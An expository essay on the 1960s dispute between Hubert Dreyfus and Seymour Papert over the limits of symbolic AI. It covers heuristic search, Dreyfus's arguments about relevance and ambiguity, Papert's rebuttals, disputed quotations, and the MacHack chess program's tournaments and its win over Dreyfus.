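# Papert's "A Budget of Fallacies" (1968): the reply to Hubert Dreyfus on the limits of AI

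## What Dreyfus argued in 1965

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that digital computers were close to the limit of the intelligent behavior they could produce. Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician and AI researcher who later created the children's programming language Logo, replied in January 1968 with a long and angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". In *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, Stager and Martinez describe how people uneasy about AI now share Dreyfus's story as a prophecy. They recommend Papert's memo because the errors he named are just as common in today's arguments.

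The field of artificial intelligence was about ten years old when Dreyfus wrote. Its founders had announced it at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, and according to Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, most of them worked from the idea that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols by formal rules. Programmers worked out the rules for a task and wrote them by hand. A few programs also learned a little from experience, but programmers had supplied most of what a program could do with checkers or logic.

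Much of this work was essentially search. In a made-up game where each player always has three legal moves, a program that looks one move ahead has three positions to examine, two moves ahead nine, and ten moves ahead 59,049. This branching set of moves and replies is called a search tree. In a real game the branches multiply much faster, so the programmer adds a heuristic, a rule of thumb that saves work, for example by discarding moves that look unpromising. Discarding one move in three at every turn would cut the 59,049 positions to 1,024. But a heuristic can also discard a winning move. Allen Newell, who worked on chess programs, worried about queen sacrifices for this reason. A program that always considered them would waste most of its time, but one that never did would miss real chances. He once suggested that the program consider them occasionally, at random. Dreyfus replied that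 it should consider a sacrifice when it is relevant, and that reply already contains much of his case.

### Simon's predictions and the RAND paper

Herbert Simon, Newell's collaborator and one of the founders of the field, said in a 1957 talk that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He also made four forecasts for the next ten years, which Dreyfus quotes at the start of his paper (*Alchemy*, for short). A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. Because these forecasts were so definite, Dreyfus could judge the field by its own expectations instead of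 inventing a standard for it.

Dreyfus had come to the subject through his students. Some of them also studied with Marvin Minsky, the founder of MIT's AI laboratory, and they told Dreyfus that AI researchers were about to solve the problems of perception and understanding he was teaching. Science 85's *The Black Knight of A.I* (1985) explains that if the students were right, his school of philosophy was wrong, because he followed the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that the mind works against a background of shared human practices and not by internal rules.

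Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, helped get him hired there to evaluate Newell and Simon's work. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus dates the invitation to 1963. He gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964 and turned it into the paper of December 1965, which RAND released over Newell and Simon's objections, as Brey reports. According to a note on the first page, the views are the author's alone and RAND reproduces such papers as a courtesy to its staff. The paper was also a professional risk for Dreyfus, who was still untenured at MIT, as the Harvard Department of Philosophy's *In Memoriam* notes.

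### Four fields and their difficulties

Dreyfus asked how far anyone can program a digital computer to do the simple things that children and sometimes animals do, such as playing games, solving easy problems, reading sentences and recognizing patterns. This was a more modest question than whether a robot could love or be conscious, which other philosophers were debating. He reviewed the record in four fields and reported a recurring pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties".

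In game playing, Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs were still weak. In problem solving, the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* in 1957, and its successor, the General Problem Solver, solved puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. By the end of 1962, Newell admitted that most of the problems of organizing such programs remained at least partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program that proved geometry theorems, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but none had done so by 1963.

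Machine translation had gone worst. Anthony Oettinger produced a mechanical dictionary in 1954, and five government agencies spent about $16 million on the field over the next decade. Oettinger himself then called the outlook "grim" for anyone still hoping for fully automatic, high-quality translation.

Pattern recognition fits the curve least well, because Dreyfus concedes that the field never had an easy early success. He does, however, cite deadlines that slipped. In 1957 one researcher expected a device that could read a whole page at a glance within about two years. In 1959 the best estimate for a reliable print reader was five years. In 1963 Oettinger saw no versatile print reader coming.

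All this is good evidence that researchers forecast badly, but weaker evidence about where the field would end up, since slow progress looks much the same whether the remaining problems are hard or impossible. Dreyfus recognized this. He wrote that researchers might be on a continuum where each further step takes more effort, or they might be like a man who climbs a tree and reports progress toward the moon. To show that they were like the tree-climber, he needed an account of something that people do and programs did not.

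### Three human abilities

Dreyfus found three such abilities. One is fringe consciousness, a term he adapted from William James. It means background awareness that guides a person's attention, though the person never examines it item by item. In a record Simon had published of a chess player thinking aloud, the player first notices that an enemy rook is undefended. Only then does he work through moves and replies, which Dreyfus calls "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions per move, so the player can hardly have found the rook by checking every piece against every possible defender.

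A believer in heuristics could say that the player searched unconsciously. Dreyfus had a good answer, which was to ask why, if unconscious search is that fast and accurate, the player changes to slow, awkward, conscious counting once he has spotted the rook, instead of letting the search run until the best move comes to him. Dreyfus concluded that some other kind of processing had drawn the player's eye, more like the vague awareness of other faces when one looks for a friend in a crowd. The puzzle is real, but it concerns how people find the rook, and a machine might find it differently.

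Essence/accident discrimination means seeing which features of a problem matter. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a planning program for logic problems with twelve rules for rewriting a formula. They classed eight as essential because these make a large change, such as turning "P or P" into "P", and four as inessential, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program first solved a simplified problem with the essential rules, then used the result as a plan for the full problem. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had sorted the rules themselves before the program ran. In his view, this sorting was the step that took insight, and the machine did only the remaining work.

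Ambiguity tolerance is the ability to leave meanings only as definite as the task requires. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" to a child in a crowd and "stand a mile away" to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and neither listener needs an exact distance. Dreyfus took his main example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a translation researcher who had become pessimistic. In the example, Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Any reader knows that "pen" means a playpen here, because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. He also thought it was a fantasy to give the machine an encyclopedia to consult, since the facts people know are in some sense infinite.

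Dreyfus thought that recognizing complex patterns takes all three abilities together. A person can recognize an unfamiliar Cézanne by its likeness to a typical one without being able to name a trait that all Cézannes share.

Dreyfus attributed researchers' confidence to what he called the associationist assumption, the belief that all thinking breaks down into simple, definite steps. He thought Newell and Simon's own results counted against it. They had compared a person's spoken record of solving a logic problem with the steps of their program, found five discrepancies, and still claimed to have a general framework for understanding problem solving. He said this was as if Galileo had announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects.

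### The horse race and the circle

This shows, at most, that people and programs work differently. Dreyfus accepted that a program might reach the same results in its own way, and that nobody could say in advance how close clever heuristics would come. His argument for a permanent limit is about the information a program would need.

Dreyfus illustrates the problem with betting on horses. A bettor usually looks at the horse's age, the jockey and past performance, and a machine restricted to those facts might do better than the average handicapper. But other facts sometimes decide a race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent fight with the owner. A machine that examined every fact that could matter would never finish calculating a single race, and one that ignored some to save time would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Sampling the neglected facts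 at random does not help, because somebody would first have to list them or supply routines for finding them, and nobody can complete such a list outside a closed system like chess. People escape the dilemma, in Dreyfus's view, because they hold this open-ended stock of facts on the fringe of consciousness and don't have to go through it.

This is a serious problem about relevance, and the goldenrod is a better example than it looks. But the argument depends on people being good at noticing the occasional decisive fact, and Papert would object that such descriptions exaggerate what people can do.

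Dreyfus argued that goals raise a similar difficulty. A program facing a messy problem needs a plan that separates the essential facts from the rest. Another program could write that plan only if it could already separate them, which would require a plan of its own. This regress continues until a human programmer makes the separation. People avoid it, he argued, because they start from a vague dissatisfaction and often discover what they needed only when something relieves it.

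Dreyfus saw a circularity in language, because a word's meaning depends on its context, which consists largely of other words whose meanings depend partly on that word. People leave all the words a little vague and make each one only as precise as the conversation requires. On Dreyfus's account, a computer handles only definite symbols, so it would have to fix the meaning of every word before it could fix the meaning of any. In the story of Little John, it would have to settle the meaning of "box" before it could settle the meaning of "pen", and vice versa.

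The argument depends on the premise that a digital computer lacks ambiguity tolerance "by definition", which Dreyfus mostly asserts. A program that kept several readings open and narrowed them down together would not obviously run into the circle, and he needed to show why no one could write it. He had some support from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suspected that translation and pattern recognition might require a different type of computer from any then in existence.

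### Where the boundary lies

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity into four areas, according to how far each depends on the three human abilities.

| Area | Role of meaning and context | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Irrelevant | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Non-formal | Essential, and never fully explicit | Riddles, natural language, recognizing distorted patterns | Out of reach |
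| Simple formal | Meanings fully explicit and independent of context | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, theorems in decidable mathematics | Programmable |
| Complex formal | Explicit in principle, but dependent on internal context in practice | Chess, go, theorems in undecidable mathematics | Small successes only |

Dreyfus placed most of everyday life in the non-formal area, where nobody can state behavior as exact rules over definite symbols. He argued that significant progress there and in the complex formal area would have to wait for what his summary called "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain.

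Dreyfus drew an awkward distinction between checkers and chess, though both are finite games with exact rules. He separated them because the chess tree grows too fast for a program to search without discarding branches, and he held that this difference in degree becomes in practice a difference in kind. Of the distinctions in his scheme, this was the one that faster computers and better search were most likely to undermine.

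Midway through *Alchemy*, Dreyfus takes the slowdown as a sign that the boundary "may be near". He then offers his argument about information as proof of a boundary "near or far off". By the conclusion, he says that "the boundary is near" and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion", but he gives no argument in between for how near it is. His claim that it is near rests on the disappointing record of the previous few years, and the examples of the horse race and the circle give it no further support.

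The alchemists in Dreyfus's title had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this success kept them trying to turn lead into gold for several hundred years. Dreyfus thought AI researchers were repeating the mistake, because real early results encouraged them to keep working at the wrong level. The comparison still allows that AI could succeed by other methods, since people did eventually turn lead into gold, after they gave up alchemy and worked on the atomic nucleus.

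Dreyfus never denied that some machine could be intelligent. He assumed that the brain obeys physics and chemistry, so people ought to be able to build a device like it, perhaps an analogue computer that used solutions of ions. He even granted that a digital computer with enough time and memory could simulate such a device by solving the equations that describe it. But he objected that nobody knew the equations for the brain, and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long. Granting that such a simulation is possible in principle is a large concession, because it means that the limit he claimed in principle applies to programs that work with explicit facts and rules, and that only practical obstacles prevent a digital computer from imitating the brain's physical workings. He also accepted that a machine could in principle calculate the whole tree of a finite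 game such as chess, so he called the fact that a chess program's heuristics will sometimes discard the winning line "only a practical objection".

For the short run, Dreyfus recommended that people and computers work together. A chess player who found the interesting part of the board and had a machine do the counting out "would be a formidable opponent". A mechanical dictionary would help a translator, and a machine could work out the details of a problem once a person had given it a structure. He wrote that nothing could yet be done directly toward building machines that would themselves be intelligent.

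## The errors Papert charged

Papert never finished the memo. He marked it "DRAFT — not for distribution" and listed three appendices, on infinity, chess and brains, as still to come. Its three chapters are titled "Machines", "People" and "Liars?", and the text available online breaks off partway through a numbered list of complaints in the last chapter. The draft still circulated, and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's archive has a copy among the papers of the biologist Sydney Brenner. Besides *Alchemy*, Papert was answering two articles that Dreyfus published in 1967, one on phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience as people live it) and one on why an intelligent computer would need a body.

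Papert says that he is not debating Dreyfus's conclusions. His maiden Aunt Agatha also believes that machines can't be like her, and she gives honest reasons, which are that they do not love and do not make jokes. It bothered him that readers praised Dreyfus because they liked his conclusions, and he wanted to know whether Dreyfus had given them better reasons than Aunt Agatha's. This is a fair question, and it leaves open the possibility that computers have the limits Dreyfus described even if all his arguments fail. But Papert doesn't keep to the arguments. He writes of Dreyfus's "incompetence" and "intellectual atrocities", and says that hardly a paragraph of *Alchemy* is free of technical nonsense. The abuse is sometimes funny, but it makes his good objections harder to find.

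Papert's argument is stronger when he separates three claims that Dreyfus ran together: that there is a limit to what digital computers can do, that the field has stagnated, and that the limit is near. Papert thinks the first claim is either vague or trivial. No computer can draw a round square, and no program can decide, for any given formula of the predicate calculus (the standard system of logic), whether it is valid, but people can't do these things either. Researchers would need to know where a more interesting limit lies, and Dreyfus relied on the alleged stagnation to locate it. Yet he never said how to measure progress, or how much of it would prove him wrong.

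### The unthinkable fallacy

Papert uses this name for calling a procedure impossible only because one cannot think how it could be done. His clearest example is the circle of context. Dreyfus had written that "every word must be made determinate before any word can be made determinate". Papert sets two equations beside this:

x + y = 101

x − y = 99

By the same reasoning, nobody could solve the equations, since x depends on y and y depends on x. But adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1, which settles both unknowns together.

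Dreyfus saw a similar circle in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on such things as whether a forced mate is coming, and to define those one must already know which pieces are in danger. Papert answers that programmers define things in terms of themselves all the time, and gives the factorial as an example:

If n = 0, FAC(n) = 1.

Otherwise, FAC(n) = n × FAC(n − 1).

To find FAC(3), a program needs FAC(2), which requires FAC(1), which requires FAC(0). FAC(0) is 1, so the answer is 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6. The definition refers to itself, but always for a smaller number, and the chain stops at zero. A chess program could treat danger similarly by looking one move further at a time and stopping at some depth with a rough estimate.

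These examples show that mutual dependence alone is no obstacle, but not how to write a program that understands "The box was in the pen." Whoever wrote the equations had already listed the unknowns and stated exactly how they are related. Nobody has made such a list for the toy-box story, and the hard part was finding the facts that bear on "pen". Papert knew this, since he calls ambiguity a serious problem for programs that listen, see or read, and adds that even for plain linear equations nobody knew which methods were best for a computer.

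Papert also passes over a qualification, because Dreyfus meant the circle to apply only to a machine that cannot leave anything open. Their real disagreement is therefore about whether a computer can work with something indefinite, and here Papert has a better answer than the equations. He says that the letter x can be a definite symbol in the machine while the number it stands for remains open, so Dreyfus was punning on the word "determinate".

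Working programs made use of this. A two-pass assembler, which translates a programmer's instructions into machine code, leaves some names unresolved on its first reading of the text and fills them in on the second. Adolfo Guzman's program divided line drawings of whole scenes into solid objects. It looked for places where one edge runs into another to form a T. A single T does not settle which of the three regions around it belong to an object and which to the background, so the program combined many such clues. Dreyfus had written that a machine could not see the outline of a transparent cube as facing first one way and then the other. Papert said it would be trivial to make Guzman's program do this.

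The argument about family resemblance was harder for Papert to answer. Dreyfus held that people can see a likeness between relatives who have no "exactly similar" trait in common, and that no list of traits could capture this. Papert asks whether two brothers with their father's big nose have an exactly similar trait. If the noses must match exactly, then even two photographs of the same man have nothing in common, and not even the crudest program works that way. If a rough match will do, a program can measure noses. He admits that he can't point to a program that recognizes family resemblance.

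Papert offers a thought experiment in which a sealed computer sorts cubes into two stacks, watched by observers who have no copy of its program. They will easily find approximate descriptions of its rule, but perhaps never the exact one, and they might conclude that no program could simulate a computer. People can thus fail to state a rule even while watching a machine follow it. This is a strong objection to any argument that an activity is not formalizable, especially since Dreyfus never says precisely what "formalizable" means.

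### The superhuman human fallacy

Dreyfus faulted his horse-betting machine because an intelligent person would sometimes do better. Papert replies that the same is true of any person who is not superhumanly quick, well informed and objective. He thinks Dreyfus uses "intelligence" in two senses. It means never missing the decisive fact when Dreyfus argues that machines cannot have it, but ordinary human intelligence when he tells researchers that they are deluding themselves.

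Papert is right about Dreyfus's wording, and he could have strengthened his case by citing Dreyfus's concession that the machine might beat the average handicapper, which is already ordinary human competence. But a bettor who forgets about the goldenrod allergy could have thought of it, while a machine with a fixed list of facts never could if the list omits it. The serious question in the example is how people bring in a fact that nobody listed for them. Papert put off discussing infinitely many facts to one of the appendices he had yet to write.

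Papert proposes a fairer contest that matches computers with people who have about as little knowledge. A chess program would play a beginner, and a theorem-proving program would compete with a high school sophomore. He says the computer wins under those rules. Nobody could have run such a contest for ordinary reading. Daniel Bobrow's program solved algebra problems stated in English, but it relied on the assumption that every story describes an algebraic relationship.

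### Introspection and matters of degree

In one of the 1967 articles, Dreyfus asked how a determinate process could give rise to "experienced indeterminacy". Papert says one might as well ask how small events in the nerves give rise to an experience of largeness or blueness. A person looking at a clear sky sees no sign of the separate cells in the retina. An engineer can learn nothing about how a machine could play chess from how it feels to play, and the feeling isn't even good evidence about the brain.

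This is a sound warning, but it is not entirely fair to *Alchemy*, where Dreyfus wrote that "We need not appeal to introspection" and argued from the record of a chess player thinking aloud. Such a record is mostly a report of what the player noticed, so it differs less from introspection than Dreyfus suggested. But Newell and Simon had used these records to support their theory of human thinking, so Dreyfus could fairly use them to challenge it.

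Papert also complains that Dreyfus asks yes-or-no questions about matters of degree. Some computers can play chess to some extent, so the useful questions are which computers and how well. Capacity matters too, and Papert jokes that Dreyfus recognizes no number between "twenty" and "enormous". A program that failed because its computer had too little capacity might succeed on one with a thousand or a million times as much, yet Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade.

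Papert goes too far when he says that Dreyfus never considers computing capacity. Dreyfus wrote that only experiments could determine how far faster machines and cleverer heuristics would extend the limits of AI. But in the next sentence he made the mistake of suggesting that those limits might be near without estimating what any faster machine could do.

### The amateur scientist

Papert thought that Dreyfus, as an outsider, judged research by what it had produced so far and could not tell a temporary inconvenience from a fundamental difficulty. Papert's best example is MIT's robot, a computer connected to an electronic eye and a mechanical hand. Dreyfus observed that it took minutes to pick up a block. He reasoned that a more flexible arm would need even longer calculations, and that a robot playing ping-pong would have to finish them before the ball arrived, so the outlook was "not very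 promising".

Papert explains that the slowness came from the robot's eye. The experimenters had chosen an image dissector, which a program can point at any spot in the scene, instead of a device that scans the whole scene like a television camera. The dissector was slower under some conditions, but it made programs easier to write and change, and they were still trying out many programs. They cut the time by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's article was in press, and Papert says that slightly different equipment would cut it to a fraction of a second. They were concerned with the milliseconds a program took to analyze data already in the computer. The same robot had caught a thrown ball. Papert adds that he had started the ping-pong story himself as a joke.

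Dreyfus had mistaken a choice of equipment for a problem of principle. Still, Papert says the robot could catch the ball because a ball is simple to see, so the example doesn't show much about vision in general.

Papert makes a similar point about machines that read print. Dreyfus had contrasted their late arrival with progress toward the moon. The difficulty was cost, because a machine had to be cheaper than a human transcriber. By 1968 buyers could choose among several dozen kinds. The moon project also had about 10,000 times the research budget.

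Dreyfus's worry about searching long lists of facts deserves more care than Papert gives it. Papert says that Dreyfus pictures a computer reading the telephone directory from the beginning every time it looks up a number. If the names were in random order, the computer would have to read half the book on average. If they are in alphabetical order, a program can find a name among a million in about twenty steps by opening the directory in the middle, checking which half contains the name, and repeating with that half. Hash coding, which calculates an entry's location from the name, can be faster still.

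But these methods work when the searcher knows the name. Someone who has only the number must read half the book, as Papert notes, and a reader who wonders what "pen" means does not know which fact to look up. Elsewhere Papert mentions an unsolved problem much closer to this one, which is how quickly a computer can find the point in a long list that is nearest to a given point. He writes that almost nothing is known about it. So by his own account, the telephone directory is not enough to answer Dreyfus's worry.

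Papert has a better case when he says that Dreyfus relied on old work. Ten of the 43 entries in Dreyfus's bibliography are chapters of a single 1963 anthology, and many of the programs he discusses come from it. Papert suspects that bugs spoiled the play of the early chess programs, which had played only a handful of games. He also compares AI with aviation. The pioneers built and flew whole airplanes, but later a metallurgist who could do neither might make a fundamental contribution. An onlooker who counted only finished machines would mistake this change for stagnation. But airplanes were already flying when the metallurgists arrived, and in 1968 nobody knew whether AI had reached that point. Dreyfus had also judged the field by deadlines that its own researchers had set, and a non-engineer can tell when a deadline has passed.

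### Four barriers and two theories of intelligence

Papert thinks a sensible discussion of robots has to distinguish at least four kinds of barrier. No finite machine can get past Turing Barriers, named after the mathematician Alan Turing. Theory Barriers come from what people do not yet know. Economic Barriers, which Papert says are "in Washington", come from the need for funding, since an idea might take a hundred years of one programmer's labor or a memory of a billion bits (about 125 megabytes). People Barriers come from the shortage of talented researchers.

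Papert asked which barrier stood in the way of building a mildly intelligent robot. Dreyfus and his followers saw a Turing Barrier. At the other extreme, "romantic" cyberneticists saw only a Theory Barrier, because they expected intelligence to emerge from machines with some special property, such as random connections or the ability to organize themselves. Papert said both camps held a faculty theory of intelligence, in which intelligence comes from a special property of the brain. He preferred what he called an epistemological theory, in which intelligence comes from knowledge and definable operations on it. To see the world, a machine needs to know about light, shadow, perspective and what makes objects stable. This knowledge is finite, but one programmer with one IBM 7094 might not get through it all, so Papert thought the main obstacles were a lack of money and people.

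Papert's strongest reply to Dreyfus on stagnation is that if intelligence takes a great deal of knowledge, small programs will not have much of it, and their failures are little evidence of what a large one could do. All the programs Dreyfus discussed had taken far less work than a new programming language or a big time-sharing system. Papert finds it almost perverse that someone who thinks the task infinitely difficult attaches any importance to these programs.

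The scheme fits Dreyfus badly, however. He had conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain, so his limit applied only to programs that work with explicit facts and rules. Papert's scheme includes no barrier of that kind. Stager and Martinez say that Dreyfus kept mistaking Theory Barriers for Turing Barriers, which is a reasonable criticism of his confidence but obscures his concession.

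Papert's own theory was just as untested, since nobody in 1968 had built the large system he described. A machine with more knowledge also has more to search through when it needs the one relevant fact. Papert would have said that part of its knowledge would be about where to look. He may have been right, but Dreyfus doubted this, and Papert had no program that demonstrated it.

### The disputed quotations

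The chapter called "Liars?" is about honesty. Dreyfus had accused AI researchers of producing "intellectual smog", and in 1967 he wrote of deliberate confusions over a proof that a machine had supposedly found. The theorem was the *pons asinorum*, or bridge of asses, which states that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. Call the triangle ABC, with AB equal to AC. A common school proof draws an extra line from A to the base. The other proof, as ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012) sets it out, draws nothing and compares the triangle with its own mirror image, ACB:

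- AB in the first triangle equals AC in the second.
- AC in the first equals AB in the second.
- Angle A is the same in both.

Two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them are equal. So angle B in the first triangle equals angle C in the second. Both are angles of the same triangle, which completes the proof.

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby credited this proof to Gelernter's geometry program in a book review. Dreyfus quoted him and remarked on the contrast between Ashby's excitement and such an old and trivial proof. Papert restores a sentence that Dreyfus left out, in which Ashby says that the proof is so simple that it fits in about three lines. (Dreyfus was working from a manuscript that Ashby had lent him, so the wording may have differed, though nothing indicates that it did.) Papert is right that the omission matters, because Dreyfus had suggested that a naive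 reader would take the result for something grand. But Papert also quotes Ashby's next sentence, which says that the proof settles "forever the question whether a machine can really produce something new". Papert calls Ashby's claim very mild, although this is a bigger boast than anything Dreyfus quoted.

The claim that a computer invented the proof was also false. According to Papert, Minsky proposed some rules for proving theorems at the Dartmouth meeting in 1956, and people found the proof by trying the rules by hand, before anyone had written a program. As the story spread, "Minsky's rules suggested" became "a computer invented". Minsky confirmed in 1981 that he had found the proof by simulating a machine by hand, and ThatsMaths adds that Pappus of Alexandria had discovered it around the year 320. The legend was still in print in 1990, when Deakin's *From Pappus to today* opened with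 a passage that credits a computer and asks why no child had ever found the proof. ThatsMaths reports that at least one child did find it, but the examiner marked it wrong.

Dreyfus was therefore right that the proof was old and that people were exaggerating what machines had done. But the story had grown as people retold it, not through deliberate confusion, and Dreyfus had added to it by listing the theorem among the successes of Gelernter's program. Papert points out that Gelernter's papers never mention it. Dreyfus also called it the first theorem in Euclid, when it is the fifth proposition. Papert made a smaller mistake in saying that Gelernter's program was proving theorems by 1958. Gelernter and his colleagues reported in *Empirical explorations of the geometry theorem machine* (1960) that it proved its first in early spring 1959.

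Dreyfus made a more serious charge against Simon, that he had hidden failures. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had played badly, and Dreyfus wrote that they did not report their difficulties when they spoke again. Instead, according to Dreyfus, Simon published an article in October 1962 about a program for "highly creative" chess endgames, which gave the impression that his chess prediction had almost come true. Papert replies that the article was about people, who followed a set of rules to find mating combinations in the middle game. Simon called the rules a program by analogy. He also mentioned in four places that the rules depended on checks, a restriction Dreyfus accused him of playing down.

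Papert adds that a February 1963 report described the chess programs as mediocre, and that Dreyfus himself quotes it a few pages later. The report shows that the group did not keep silent. It is weaker evidence of Simon's own candor, since Dreyfus's bibliography lists Newell as its only author. Papert also leaves out that Dreyfus had praised Newell for "a candor rare in the field".

Papert is right about Dreyfus's use of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Dreyfus quoted Wiener as saying that chess machines could answer a master's moves with textbook moves up to some point in the middle game, but omitted Wiener's next sentence, which said that when the machines go wrong they "go very wrong and commit absurdities". Papert was not perfectly accurate himself. He quoted Dreyfus as saying that researchers were hypnotized by the assumption that "intelligence" is a continuum, but Dreyfus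 used "thinking" in the 1965 text. Papert may have taken the word from the 1967 printing, which he says contained some major changes, and the meaning is much the same either way.

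## The chess game and what it showed

Dreyfus was misquoted too, as saying that no program could beat even a ten-year-old at chess. The Chess.com writer billwall repeats this common story in *MacHack Attack*, and CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, a history on an anthropology blog, has a similar version. In *Alchemy*, Dreyfus made the narrower claim that the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. He also mentioned that an earlier program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player, so he knew that a machine could beat a person.

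Dreyfus did write that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". But the sentence began with "Still" and went on to say that the world championship Simon had forecast was only two years away. So he was describing the state of chess programs in 1965, and his description was doubtful. A few pages earlier, he had quoted a judgment that Alex Bernstein's program played two "passable amateur games" in 1957. His review of game playing also left out a program by Alan Kotok and other MIT students, which could beat amateurs by 1962, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*.

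Dreyfus's theory committed him to much more than that sentence did. He held that significant progress in chess would require a different sort of computer, because a program has to drop branches before it can judge reliably whether they are worth searching further. If he was right, chess programs that relied on heuristics would stay weak however hard people worked on them.

### How MacHack chose its moves

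Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT's AI laboratory, had played chess against university students since third grade. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), he recalls finding a printout of the analysis by Kotok's program in an office at Stanford and being horrified by it. The program examined the four best-looking moves at first, then three, two and finally one as it went further down the tree. Greenblatt thought that following a single move, picked by a rough guess, added almost nothing but noise. He began writing his own program, MacHack, in November 1966, according to CASTAC.

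MacHack scored every legal move for plausibility, using tables of which pieces attacked or controlled which squares. In tournaments it examined the 15 most plausible moves, the 15 most plausible replies to each, and then 9, 9 and 7 moves at the next three turns. That makes 15 × 15 × 9 × 9 × 7 = 127,575 lines of play. With 30 legal moves at every turn, a full search to the same depth would cover 24.3 million lines.

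A search that stops after a fixed number of turns can stop in the middle of an exchange. If its last move is queen takes queen, the program scores the position as if it had won a queen, although a pawn is about to recapture. MacHack therefore kept following captures until the position was quiet.

In *Mac Hack VI competes* (2010), Lawrence Krakauer, who worked with the team, describes an early game in which an opponent gave up two pieces and a pawn to draw the program's king into the middle of the board. The program was well ahead in material and did not detect the danger, so it went on developing its other pieces until the opponent checkmated it. Greenblatt then added rules about king safety. This fits Dreyfus's complaint that programmers, not programs, decided which features of a problem mattered.

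In a later game, a strong player watching in the laboratory spotted a forced checkmate that began with a queen sacrifice. MacHack's plausibility score ranked this move last. But the sacrifice gave check, and Greenblatt had programmed MacHack to examine every check, however bad it looked, so it found the mate and won. Newell had worried about this kind of move. MacHack found it without any general sense of relevance, though it could still have missed a quiet sacrifice without check.

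MacHack entered its first tournament in Boston in January 1967, connected to the laboratory by a teletype and a telephone line. It drew one game and lost four. Chess for All Ages' *That 'History-Making Tournament'* (2017) reprints the report by the tournament director, Benjamin Landey, who called it a beginner. Its first official rating was 1239, when the average American tournament player had about 1500. (Greenblatt later remembered a draw against Landey himself, but the printed game was against a player named Conroy.)

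The program improved quickly. By Greenblatt's account, it won one game out of five at its second tournament, then won three and drew one at its third. Billwall counts only three wins in all of 1967, which contradicts Greenblatt's recollection. The program's official rating rose to 1338 by June and 1493 later in the year, and Greenblatt put its best performance in a single tournament at about 1820. Kuck (1968), in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, called it the first program to play a creditable amateur tournament game, and noted that it had won a trophy for class D (ratings from 1200 to 1399).

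### The game against Dreyfus

Papert says he had the pleasure of arranging for Dreyfus to play MacHack. Greenblatt remembers that Gerald Sussman, a member of the group and later an MIT professor, brought Dreyfus over and offered him a friendly game. Both accounts could be true if Papert had the idea and Sussman invited Dreyfus.

*Mac Hack VI (Computer)*, a page in the Chessgames database, dates the game to 1967, and Greenblatt places it before the program's first tournament. If Greenblatt is right, the program was about two months old and roughly as strong as a beginner when it beat Dreyfus.

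Dreyfus played White and lost in 37 moves. According to billwall, he was already in trouble when he found a move that threatened the program's queen. The program escaped by checking him repeatedly with that queen until it could force an exchange of queens, and it later checkmated him in the middle of the board. Papert wrote that the machine had won "effortlessly", but Simon, who watched, called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers" (weak players). A chess coach who annotated the game after Dreyfus's death, in *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated*, judged him to be simply a beginner.

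The game was a poor test of how well computers could play chess, and was embarrassing because Dreyfus was the one who lost. The tournaments are much better evidence, since MacHack played many opponents there and got a rating on the same scale as they did.

### A fact or a prediction

SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, reprinted the game. According to Papert, its only comment was a quotation from Dreyfus saying that programs could not play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. Papert asked in reply whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence if he had known a strong program was about to appear.

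Dreyfus was right that his sentence described the present. Papert quotes the phrase with dots in place of "Still", the word that shows this, which is a little awkward in a memo that accuses Dreyfus of trimming quotations. But Papert was right that the sentence had a purpose in Dreyfus's argument. Dreyfus used the weakness of existing programs as evidence that the boundary of AI was near, so he could not treat a better program as irrelevant.

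Papert then asked whether MacHack was a "significant" development, and thought that either answer would weaken Dreyfus's argument. If it was not significant, because it was not a world champion and did not think like a person, then Dreyfus had only denied that machines would be superhuman, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves. If it was significant, then Dreyfus's method had led to a wrong conclusion about chess, and nobody could tell where else to trust it.

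In 1968 Dreyfus could defend his position, because his scheme allowed for small successes in chess and a program still below the average tournament player could count as one. But he never said how well a program would have to play for him to call the success large, so no result short of the world championship could clearly count against him.

### Chess and checkers

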